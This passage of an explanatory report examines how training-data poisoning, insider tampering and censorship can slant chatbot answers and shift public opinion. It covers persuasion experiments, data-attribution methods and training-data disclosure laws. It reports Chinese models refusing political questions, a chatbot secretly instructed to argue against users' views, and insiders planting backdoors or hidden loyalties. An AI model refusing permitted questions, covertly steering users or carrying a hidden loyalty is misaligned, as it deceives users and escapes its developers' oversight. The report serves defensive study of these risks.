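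Pan and Xu tested other explanations for the gap. If Chinese training data were the main cause, asking in English should have removed most of the gap, but language mattered much less than where a company was based. If the Chinese models were just weaker, they should also have done badly on 30 less sensitive political questions, but the gap shrank on those. ChatGLM refused least of the Chinese models and was the only one released before the Measures took effect, though its university origins might also explain its lower refusal rate. The study is observational and cannot prove that regulation caused the refusals. Three of its four Chinese models are old, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's frequent refusals in the 2026 audit described earlier suggest that the pattern has lasted.

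Blocking can also be imprecise. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. Companies outside China that build products on Chinese models may unknowingly pass on such gaps.

### The American rule on ideological neutrality

President Trump signed an order on 23 July 2025 that covers only the language models that US federal agencies buy. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) requires these models to be truthful, acknowledge uncertainty and be neutral. It bars developers from intentionally encoding "partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or they are "readily accessible to the end user". Vendors can meet this last condition by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or evaluations. The one ideology the order names to keep out is diversity, equity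 and inclusion, under which it lists concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the White House budget office (OMB) lists what AI vendors must give federal agencies. At a minimum, vendors must provide a usage policy, a summary document about the model, user guides and a way to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask for system prompts, bias tests and details of any changes the developer made to satisfy a foreign government. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

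Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final version drops the ban on ideological judgments. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factual questions accurately and objectively, and must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, but formal rulemaking is still to come, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

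The Pentagon was firmer a day later. In a memo of 20 October, it told its buyers that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory and gave them template language to enforce the principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

AP's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025) compares the order to China's approach and argues that it encourages companies to censor their chatbots. The comparison is partly fair, because officials decide what counts as ideological and a company that wants federal contracts may adjust the model it sells to everyone. But the legal differences are substantial. An American company can release its model without selling to the government, and one that does sell can comply with the order through disclosure. China's rules apply to services for the public and require registration before launch.

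### The insider

An employee who secretly alters training uses a developer's access without the company's consent. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a few people inside a leading company could give its models a hidden loyalty to themselves, and that these models might pass it on to later models they help build.

Laboratory work supports part of this argument. In most of the poisoning experiments described earlier, researchers acted as insiders by placing text directly in the training data. But the backdoors they installed produced only narrow behaviours, such as gibberish or a switch of language. It would be much harder to instil a loyalty that guides a model in situations the person instilling it never foresaw, and none of these experiments did so.

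Real cases are few and cruder. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, said in 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a model's training. The interference disrupted the work but is not known to have given the model an opinion. If xAI's account is right, an insider also made the change to Grok, which affected only its instructions. There is no public evidence that an insider has secretly altered a commercial model's weights to give it a political view.

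An insider would have large advantages over an outsider. An employee with permission to edit the data could bypass the crawlers and filters that stop most planted comments, keep any triggers intact and place the poisoned documents late in training. The employee's main obstacles are colleagues, access logs and the chance that another team retrains the model. Outsiders face none of these obstacles and lose little if an attempt fails.

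### Editing or undisclosed influence

One argument for treating developers' choices as legitimate editing is that developers have to choose, because no neutral collection of text exists. Even Wikipedia's judgments about which sources are reliable are disputed, and its co-founder Larry Sanger wants it to drop what he calls "source blacklists". On this view, a developer that removes spam, favours scientific papers or trains a chatbot not to recommend candidates exercises judgment as a newspaper editor does, and people who dislike the result can use another product.

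The comparison with a newspaper works less well for readers. Newspaper readers can see the whole article and compare it with a rival's, and they often know the owner's politics. A chatbot's user gets a private answer in a neutral tone and can't see the instructions or documents behind it. As Pan and Xu point out, a censored chatbot usually still replies, so its users may not realise that anything is missing.

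Disclosure is a better way to tell the two apart than intent, because outsiders can rarely establish intent. The American order's test is whether a judgment is readily accessible to the user. This works fairly well for a system prompt, which a company can publish in full, but badly for training data. Musk announced his plan to rewrite the corpus, but a user of the resulting model would still have no way to tell which facts the rewrite had changed.

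Disclosure is also not enough by itself. China publishes its content rules, but that doesn't help a student who asks about Liu Xiaobo and gets an answer about a Japanese scientist. Leaving things out can be an editorial choice, but a developer that knowingly lets a model give false answers is deceiving its users, whatever its published policy says.

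## From a slanted answer to public opinion

An altered answer can change public opinion only if people read it and some of them believe it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, call these the "receive" and "accept" steps. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure only the second step, because the researchers pay people to talk to the chatbot.

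### Who asks, and who opens the sources

In August 2026, 15% of American adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier, according to Pew Research Center polling reported in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026). Another 65% never did, and only 1% preferred chatbots to other ways of getting news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that weekly use for news had risen from 7% to 10% worldwide. Press Gazette reports that the Reuters Institute found no increase in the United States, which seems to conflict with Pew's result. The two surveys asked different questions, which may explain the difference.

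Fewer people ask about elections. In October, 8% of American adults were using chatbots for information about the midterms, according to Van Green's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026). Of these users, 76% wanted candidates' positions, 71% were checking claims they had come across elsewhere, and 40%, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to choose (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). Verasight asked a broader question in *Views on AI in elections* (2026), and 56% of respondents said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so up to 44% did at least occasionally.

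Many more people see AI answers without asking for them. Eddy (2026) reports in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* that 77% of American adults see these summaries at least sometimes. Most searches aren't about politics, though, and Google turns the summaries off for some questions about breaking news.

Readers could catch some false claims by opening the sources. Across 27 countries and territories, 4% of everyone the Reuters Institute surveyed said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original news source. Since only 9% used chatbots for news at all, that is roughly

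4 ÷ 9 ≈ 0.44, or 44%

of users. People may overstate how often they check. When Pew analysed actual Google searches from March 2025, users clicked on links less often if an AI summary appeared, as Lieb (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links*, reports.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a hidden slant under conditions close to everyday use. They built a chatbot and recruited registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For one group, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. It could do so for a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only where it fitted naturally. The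 other two groups used the chatbot without this instruction. At the end, one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The eight weeks of hidden argument shifted opinion on a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could be zero. The single open conversation shifted it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the hidden argument had a detectable effect, about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

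One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot raised it in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics partway through to create more openings. Conversations with real users may offer even fewer openings. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that elections or voting came up in 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, and requests for a voting recommendation in 0.01%.

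But even among people who received the hidden argument, the estimated effect was only about a fifth of the open conversation's. The hidden passages about basic income had a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Timing probably also explains some of the gap, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while a hidden argument might have come weeks before the final survey.

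People in the hidden-argument group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues argue that the risk of losing customers would discourage a company from trying the same thing. An outsider who poisons the company's model doesn't face that risk.

### What open persuasion can do

AI can be very persuasive when it argues openly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people argued for British policies in text conversations. The AI systems shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who had researched the issues and could win cash prizes. In another experiment, AI raised donations to a charity by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

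The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. Its replies averaged 294 words, while the debaters' averaged 54. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. People whose partner made more false claims were hardly any more likely to think the partner had lied.

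When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

### Slants that readers do not notice

A poisoned model would more often state a false claim or favour one side in passing than argue a case at length. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) tested something similar by showing 2,004 people mock search results. People who saw a slanted AI summary expressed views closer to its position than people who saw no summary, and the summary changed attitudes more when it was at the top of the page.

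Writing suggestions can also influence the writer. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024), people wrote about social issues with an AI system that suggested slanted ways to continue. Across two experiments, the 2,582 participants' views moved towards the position the suggestions favoured, and most participants did not notice the slant. Warning them before or after writing did not prevent the shift, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*.

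Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of about half a point on a five-point scale. If that is right, the effect was about as large as that of the open conversation in the basic income experiment, though the issues and questions were different. Apparently, a slant that people don't notice can shift opinions as much as an open argument when the subject is certain to come up, as it was here because the researchers chose what people would write about.

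Noticing a slant may not help much either. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), people's opinions moved towards a partisan chatbot's, in some cases against their own party's position. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), which reviews this experiment, says recognising the bias gave people little protection.

### Why poisoning might do less, or more

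These experiments could overstate what poisoning can do. In the strongest ones, the researchers told the model to persuade, and it made dozens of claims in a conversation of about 14 minutes. A poisoned model has no such instruction and may mention the planted claim once or not at all. Participants also got the slanted material every time, whereas most real campaigns alter only some of a chatbot's answers.

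The experiments may also understate the effect, because most concerned subjects on which people already had opinions and could find other information. On a new subject, a reader may have neither. The 2024 experiment with partisan chatbots found similar effects among people who knew nothing about the topics beforehand, which suggests that a chatbot can form opinions as well as change them, though it does not show that the effect is larger for such people. In a data void, a reader who looks for a second source may find only more pages from the same campaign.

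A slant could also last for years, much longer than the eight weeks of the basic income experiment. The weekly surveys in that experiment showed no clear sign that the effect was building up, but repeated exposure might instead keep renewing an effect that would otherwise fade. No experiment has tested this over years. Velez and colleagues also acknowledge that a small average effect across millions of people could matter in a close election.

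Planted claims may also reach people who never use chatbots. A journalist might take a false claim from a chatbot and publish it, and an encyclopedia might then cite the article. The claim would have a reputable source, which other chatbots could retrieve and future models could learn from. This is plausible, since Wikipedia articles have already cited Pravda pages, but no one seems to have measured how often it happens or how many people it affects.

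### An illustrative calculation

A rough calculation shows how the receive and accept steps combine:

average shift = share who ask × share of answers altered × shift per person

The last term is the shift among people who get an altered answer. **This is an illustration, not an estimate of any real campaign.** It starts with the 8% of American adults who asked chatbots about the midterms. It assumes that 5% of answers are altered, the share that supported a false claim in the audit by Alyukov and colleagues. The basic income experiment suggests a shift of about 2 points per person, because the hidden instruction shifted the whole group by 1 point but increased the share who received the argument by only 51 percentage points. The result is

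0.08 × 0.05 × 2 = 0.008 percentage points

or about eight people in every 100,000. The table changes one or more of the assumptions. The figures of 0.1% and 80% are invented.

| Case | Share who ask | Answers altered | Shift per person (points) | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-covered subject, slant in passing | 8% | 5% | 2 | 0.008 |
| Well-covered subject, open argument | 8% | 5% | 21 | 0.084 |
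| Data void that few people ask about | 0.1% | 80% | 2 | 0.0016 |
| Data void that is suddenly in the news | 8% | 80% | 2 | 0.13 |
| The same void, with open argument | 8% | 80% | 21 | 1.3 |

Doubling any of the three factors doubles the result, so the factor that varies most matters most. In the table, the shift per person varies about tenfold, the share of answers altered sixteenfold, and the share of people who ask eightyfold. For most planted claims, the share who ask is probably far below 0.1%. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly expect exposure to matter more than persuasiveness in mass persuasion.

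Answers are easier to alter in a data void, where little has been written about a subject, but few people usually ask about such subjects. The obscure void in the table therefore has less effect than the well-covered subject. The danger is greatest when many people suddenly start asking about an obscure subject before reliable reporting appears. A developer doesn't need a void, because it could alter every answer on the well-covered subject and produce an average shift of 0.16 points with the same passing slant.

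The calculation probably overstates the effect on well-covered subjects. The 8% covers every kind of election question, and far fewer people would ask about any single claim. The 5% comes from questions about known Russian falsehoods, and those questions are not typical. Multiplying the factors also assumes that people who ask are as easy to influence as everyone else, but they may be harder to influence. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 18% of the most intensive news consumers used chatbots for news, compared with 7% of those who got news once a day, and politically engaged people tend to be the hardest to persuade.

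### Opinions, facts and trust

A chatbot may change factual beliefs more easily than opinions that rest on values. Opinions on whether a government should pay everyone a basic income depend partly on values, which people may hold to whatever a chatbot tells them. But a reader who asks whether police arrested 183 people for arson, and has heard nothing else about it, has little reason to doubt the answer. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which talking with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by more, on average, than the open conversation in their own study changed opinions on basic income.

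For a planted fact, the third factor in the calculation becomes the share of readers who believe it. If we guess that half of them do, the obscure void in the table would leave 0.04% of the population with a false belief, or 40 people in every 100,000. The corresponding shift in opinion was fewer than two people in every 100,000. But a false belief might not change anyone's vote. A reader could believe the story about arson and still hold the same views on climate policy or policing.

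Poisoning could also do harm by making people stop trusting chatbots, even if they believed none of the planted claims. Trust is already limited. In Haner's figures, 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes. The Reuters Institute found that 44% of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users.

Some distrust is healthy because it leads people to check. Chatbot users who open a news source are more likely than search or social media users to say they want to verify the story. But a third of people who use chatbots for news also ask them whether a source is reliable. If those people distrusted every answer, they would lose a way of catching false claims, including claims from other sources. None of these experiments tested whether news of poisoning makes people more careful or makes them dismiss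 accurate answers too.

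## Tracing an answer back to its sources

Researchers use data attribution to try to identify which training documents led a model to give a particular answer, such as a false claim. The two main methods are searching for documents that resemble the answer and estimating how the answer would have changed if the model had been trained without a given document. Both require the training data, which the leading companies keep secret, so outsiders usually have only citations and public summaries to work from.

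| Method | What it needs | What it can find | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text matching | All the training text | Passages with the same wording as the answer | Misses paraphrases |
| Influence estimates | Training text and weights | Documents whose removal would probably change the answer | Inaccurate for large models, and worse when many documents repeat a claim |
| Retrieval by similarity | Training text | Documents about the same thing | A similar document may not contain the claim |
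| Chatbot citations | Access to the chatbot | Pages fetched for this answer | Reveal nothing about the weights |
| Public summaries | Nothing | Broad kinds of training data | Too general to trace an answer |

### Matching the words

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that highlights phrases in an Olmo model's answer that also appear word for word in its training data. For one Olmo 2 model, the tool searches 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents, covering every stage of training. Tracing an answer of average length (458 tokens) takes about 4.5 seconds.

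Searching trillions of tokens for every answer would take far too long, so the developers built an index in advance. The index is a list of sequences, one starting at each position in the training text, sorted as a dictionary sorts words. To check a stretch of the answer, the tool finds where it would belong in that list. The training passage that shares the longest opening with it will be right before or after that place, so the tool needs only one lookup for each starting position in the answer. Doubling the training text adds only about one step to a lookup.

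Most matches are everyday phrases, so the tool multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each matching phrase and keeps the phrases with the lowest products, which tend to be long or contain rare words. It then fetches up to ten documents for each phrase and ranks them by relevance to the conversation. In one example, an Olmo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the tool found web pages containing the same words and gave their addresses. It could just as quickly find the pages behind a hoax that a model had copied.

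Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of a model's output, or even as supporting evidence. A common sentence may appear in thousands of documents, and the tool shows only ten of them, chosen at random. The model might also have produced the sentence without being trained on any of them, as happened in the retraining experiment described earlier.

The matching words may also have little to do with the point at issue. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the tool to a model's moral judgments and found 86% of the matching tokens in the model's preliminary reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision itself. A decision is only a few words long, so it could not have contained many of the matches, but the result still suggests that word matching reveals little about why a model reached one verdict rather than another.

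The method can fail when text is reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables. Each new name cut a match short, leaving fragments that many documents shared, so the true source no longer ranked first for longer passages. False claims can change in the same way. Models in the bushfire experiment kept the planted story but not its number, and the remaining words could match any honest report of an arson case.

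### The influence formula

The direct way to measure a document's influence is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the answers. Training a large model takes weeks, so nobody could do this for billions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula for the influence of a training document z on an answer z′:

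I(z, z′) = ∇L(θ, z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ, z)

Here θ stands for the finished model's weights and L for the prediction error that training reduces. The formula has three parts:

- ∇L(θ, z′) is the gradient on the answer. For each weight, it gives how fast the error on the answer would change if that weight increased slightly.
- ∇L(θ, z) is the same quantity for the training document.
- H is the Hessian, which measures how sharply the average training error curves as the weights move. A high curvature means that the training data as a whole hold a weight firmly in place. The inverse, H⁻¹, therefore gives less importance to firmly held weights and more to loosely held ones.

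The raised T means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. A positive score predicts that the answer would have been less likely without the document.

Suppose a tiny model with two weights was trained on 1,000 documents and wrongly names a hoaxer's band as the one that played its first gig at the Boardwalk. The first weight affects all the model's answers about bands and has a curvature of 4. The second affects only its answers about the club and has a curvature of 1. The gradient on the wrong answer is (2, 1).

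| Document | Gradient | Gradient divided by curvature | Influence on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| General article about Manchester bands | (2, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0 = 1 |
| Hoaxer's page | (0, 3) | (0, 3) | 2 × 0 + 1 × 3 = 3 |

The hoaxer's page has three times the influence of the general article. Removing the page would raise the error on the false answer by about 3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.003. Without the Hessian correction, the general article would have ranked first, with a score of 4 against 3. The correction lowers the article's score because many other documents affect the same weight, so removing one would make little difference.

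### What the estimates leave out

In a real model the weights also affect one another, so the Hessian is a grid with a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 8 billion weights, the grid has 64 billion billion entries, far too many to compute or store. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three shortcuts. GradSim ignores the Hessian and measures how similar the two gradients are. TrackStar estimates curvature from how gradients vary together across many examples. K-FAC approximates each layer's Hessian using much smaller grids. In this comparison, all three also compressed the gradients to save space.

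The formula relies on assumptions that usually don't hold for language models. It assumes that training has reached a point of lowest error, but developers normally stop before that. It also scores one document at a time, while propaganda networks publish the same false claim on many websites. If a hundred websites carry the claim, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each can get a low score even though together they caused the answer.

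In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested several methods by further training the small model GPT-2, retraining it 400 times and comparing the outcomes with each method's predictions.

| Method | What it needs from training | Correlation with real retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | A replay of the whole run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | Copies of the model saved at several points | 0.39 |
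| EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC | The finished model only | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | The finished model only | 0.18 |

The accurate method therefore depends on records that usually only the developer has. Even replaying the training run can give poor estimates. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that existing replay methods assumed a simpler rule for updating the weights than the one most developers use. Correcting this raised the correlation for GPT-2 from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84, depending on the learning rate. For a Llama model with a billion weights, the corrected correlation was still only 0.28 at the highest learning rate tested.

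In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) train one copy of the model slightly towards its own answer and another copy away from it. They then look for the training texts on which the two copies differ most. When they removed those texts and retrained the model, its error on the answer rose more than when they removed the texts that rival methods picked. But they ran this test on only four sentences, with a small model. They also point out that open-ended writing can combine facts and style from many documents, so there may be no single correct source.

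### Whether the estimates find the right documents

Two evaluations in late 2026 tested whether attribution methods find the documents that taught a model a fact. For *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (October 2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, which the model could learn only from the documents stating them. For a fact stated in N documents, they counted how many of those documents were among the N that the method ranked highest.

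The methods did much worse when more documents contained the same fact. With one document per fact, a method called TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. With 50, it found fewer than 10% of them, and another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. When the researchers added documents that looked like the test questions but contained none of the answers, TRAK found almost nothing. Keyword search did well throughout because the invented facts used distinctive words. For a hoax with an unusual name, a keyword search of the training data may be the best place to start.

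Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to two features of the standard calculation. A document's score averages over all its tokens, although only a few of them state the fact. The usual measure of error also hides those few tokens once the model has learned them. If p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token, then

gradient of the usual error = (1 − p) × gradient of the log-odds error

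where the log-odds error is −log[p ÷ (1 − p)]. At p = 0.99, the usual gradient is only a hundredth of the other one, so the words a model has learned best contribute least to the score. Using log-odds and counting only the highest-scoring tokens raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. The log-odds change also helped on an older test with real facts. Removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retraining had cut the model's accuracy by 8%, and with the new measure it cut accuracy by 40%. The study covered only one-token answers and facts learned in fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much the correction would help with pretraining data.

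In November, Sindlinger and colleagues tested pretraining directly, using small models and real facts such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They trained one model on Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that named both halves of a fact. Judging from their figures, the first model knew roughly 660 of the facts whose sentences were removed, and the second failed on only 261 of these. The second model still knew the other 60% or so, perhaps because it inferred them from related text or because the filter missed some wordings. This makes it hard to say that a particular set of sentences taught the model those facts.

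The researchers then tested whether the three shortcuts could find the removed sentences for the 261 facts that did depend on them. At best, 26% of the ten highest-ranked sentences named both halves of the fact, and 35% did for a second collection of text. With K-FAC on the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten named only one half, and some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." These sentences may have contributed to the model's answers, since a model trained on more mentions of a city is more likely to give that city as an answer. But they would not help an investigator looking for the source of a claim.

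The search was also easier than a real one, because it covered a sample of 5 million sentences plus every sentence that contained both halves of the fact. The same methods did much better on some points of grammar, where up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained the relevant construction. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that such errors could lead people to blame the wrong source or delete harmless data.

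### Searching by meaning, and models built for tracing

Retrieval by similarity compares the meaning of an answer with the meaning of each document, so it needs no gradients. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained nine models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles, asked them questions about the articles and searched for the article behind each answer. Some questions were disguised, for instance by surrounding them with unrelated text. The collection also contained near-copies of the articles that lacked the facts needed to answer. The best standard search method had a correct source in its top ten results 37.3% of the time, and a ranking program trained for the task reached 52.2%. A search of billions of web pages would have to distinguish the source from far more near-copies.

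Some developers instead build tracing into the model. In *DebugLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to name the dataset behind an answer when the prompt contains a special marker, which is a harmless use of a backdoor. The models named the right one of five datasets about 96% of the time, but the datasets covered very different subjects, and a separate small classifier did slightly better. For most claims learned from the web, the label might just be "Common Crawl". In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) offer finer detail with Steerling-8B, which can retrieve related passages from about 11 billion pieces of training text. The retrieval is still a similarity search, and they describe it as a proxy for influence, not a causal account. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) goes further with a design whose predictions pass through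 stored patterns linked to training text. So far, none of these designs can trace an answer from a leading commercial model.

### Citations and provenance records

The links under a chatbot's answer come from retrieval. The software records which pages it added to the prompt, so it can list them, but it has no comparable list of the training documents behind what the model learned. A chatbot might repeat a false claim it learned in training and cite a fetched page that only mentions the same subject. It might also cite a page that made no difference to the answer. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) checks whether the answer changes when the information is missing, and trains models to credit only information that passes this test. Outsiders can run a similar check by asking the same question with search switched off. If the false claim remains, the model either learned it or guessed it, and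 a memorisation test may help to tell which.

Provenance records can help if the developer has kept them. A useful record gives a document's address, the date it was crawled and any changes the developer made to it. Developers can also add metadata or hidden fingerprints to documents before training, as the survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) describes. With such records, a developer who learns that a website belongs to a propaganda network can find all the training text that came from that site.

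However, a web address does not identify who wrote the text. A planted comment has the address of the site where someone posted it, and most of the pages that repeated Chinese state wording were not on known government or news sites. Address records are therefore most useful against campaigns that publish on their own domains, and much less useful against text that other sites have copied.

### What the law makes developers publish

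The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the format as a "common minimal baseline". Under the template, large companies list the top 10% of scraped domains by the amount of content taken. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, companies can give less detail about licensed data and must publish the summary by the time the model goes on the EU market.

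The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while models that were already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Spanish government's data portal (datos.gob.es, 2025). Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

Most companies did not publish summaries of their training content until enforcement was close. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five in January 2026. By 7 August, AIAL, a research group in Dublin, had counted 39, with about 20 models still lacking one (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). It has since found 80 summaries and 46 models without one, and its *GPAI Training Transparency*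 page describes many of the summaries' contents as vague or incomplete. The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. The law covers anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use in the state, with exemptions for security, aircraft and national defence. Developers must publish a "high-level summary" covering 12 categories of information. These include the sources of the data, its size, how and when the developer collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the law does not define "high-level" and has no compliance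 mechanism.

OpenAI published a short document that addresses all 12 categories, and Anthropic published a more structured one, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that both are broad and omit details of particular datasets. On 29 December 2025, three days before the California law took effect, xAI sued to block it.

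### Whether an outsider could find poisoning

The EU's list of domains could expose the crudest campaigns. Most websites are small, so a Pravda site with tens of thousands of articles might well rank in the top 10% by volume if a developer had kept its pages. Anyone could check the list for known propaganda sites. A match would show that the developer had collected the site's text, but not that the model had learned anything from it.

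A list of domains would not reveal more careful poisoning, such as the 250 documents that installed a backdoor in the experiments, especially if the attacker spread them across comment sections on ordinary websites. California's broad categories are even less useful, because "publicly available web pages" applies equally to a poisoned collection and a clean one. An outsider would have to search the training text itself to find a planted claim, and developers of leading models do not allow that.

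According to the survey *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), developers keep their training data secret because they fear losing know-how and want to protect their business. How companies choose and weight data is one of the main differences between their models. Detailed lists of the data could also help copyright owners sue.

Security is another reason, and it has some merit. An attacker could use a list of the sites a developer relies on to decide where to post comments or which lapsed domains to buy. Published filters let an attacker test planted text before releasing it, and attribution tools could help someone find which kinds of document change a model most. But when Graf and colleagues tried tuning planted comments against Olmo 3's published filters, as described earlier, it brought no significant benefit.

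Openness also helps defenders. Researchers found a page of tarpit nonsense in FineWeb only because they could search the whole dataset. Closed training sets may contain similar pages, but nobody outside the companies can look for them. A regulator might avoid part of this trade-off by inspecting training sets privately. The AI Office can demand information from developers without publishing it, so it might be able to check a training set for known propaganda sites without revealing the set's sources to attackers.

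## Telling poisoning from hallucination and bias

Without access to the training text, an investigator usually has only a suspicious answer to work from, and several causes can produce the same answer. Someone may have planted the claim, or the model may have invented it, copied an honest mistake or reflected a slant in its sources. A chatbot that searches the web may also have taken the claim from a bad page.

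### Why models invent facts

A language model would hallucinate even if every document in its training data were true, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Their argument compares writing with sorting. Take an equal mix of valid statements and plausible errors, and count a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. A model that sorts this mix badly will also write badly:

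error rate when writing ≳ 2 × error rate when sorting

Language models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but a person's name gives no clue to their birthday. If the birthday wasn't in a model's training data, the model can't distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones.

For facts of this kind, the researchers derive a simpler lower bound on a pretrained model's hallucination rate, which is roughly the share of these facts that appear exactly once in its training data. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. If many items turn up only once, many others have probably not turned up at all. A model that imitates text full of birthdays will also give birthdays for people who don't appear in its training data, and nearly all of those will be wrong.

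The full bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

hallucination rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, w is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question, and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in the training text, and pretraining tends to make it small. Suppose the data contain 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. Ignoring δ, the bound is

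0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 ≈ 0.18, or 18%

Kalai and Vempala (2023) had proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which left out questions and the option of answering "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) notes that one form of that bound gives no useful limit when the training set is too large compared with the number of unseen statements.

The newer bound is a minimum, and it applies only to pretrained models. A program that answered from a fixed list and otherwise declined would never hallucinate. The bound also does not cover facts that appear often. Models rarely get national capitals wrong, but they are notorious for inventing books and articles, even though most real publications appear on many web pages. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, suggest that a neural network is a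 less reliable store of titles than a database.

A planted page has the least competition when it covers a rare fact. Models are also most likely to invent answers about rare facts, so planted answers are hardest to recognise there.

### Why tests reward guessing

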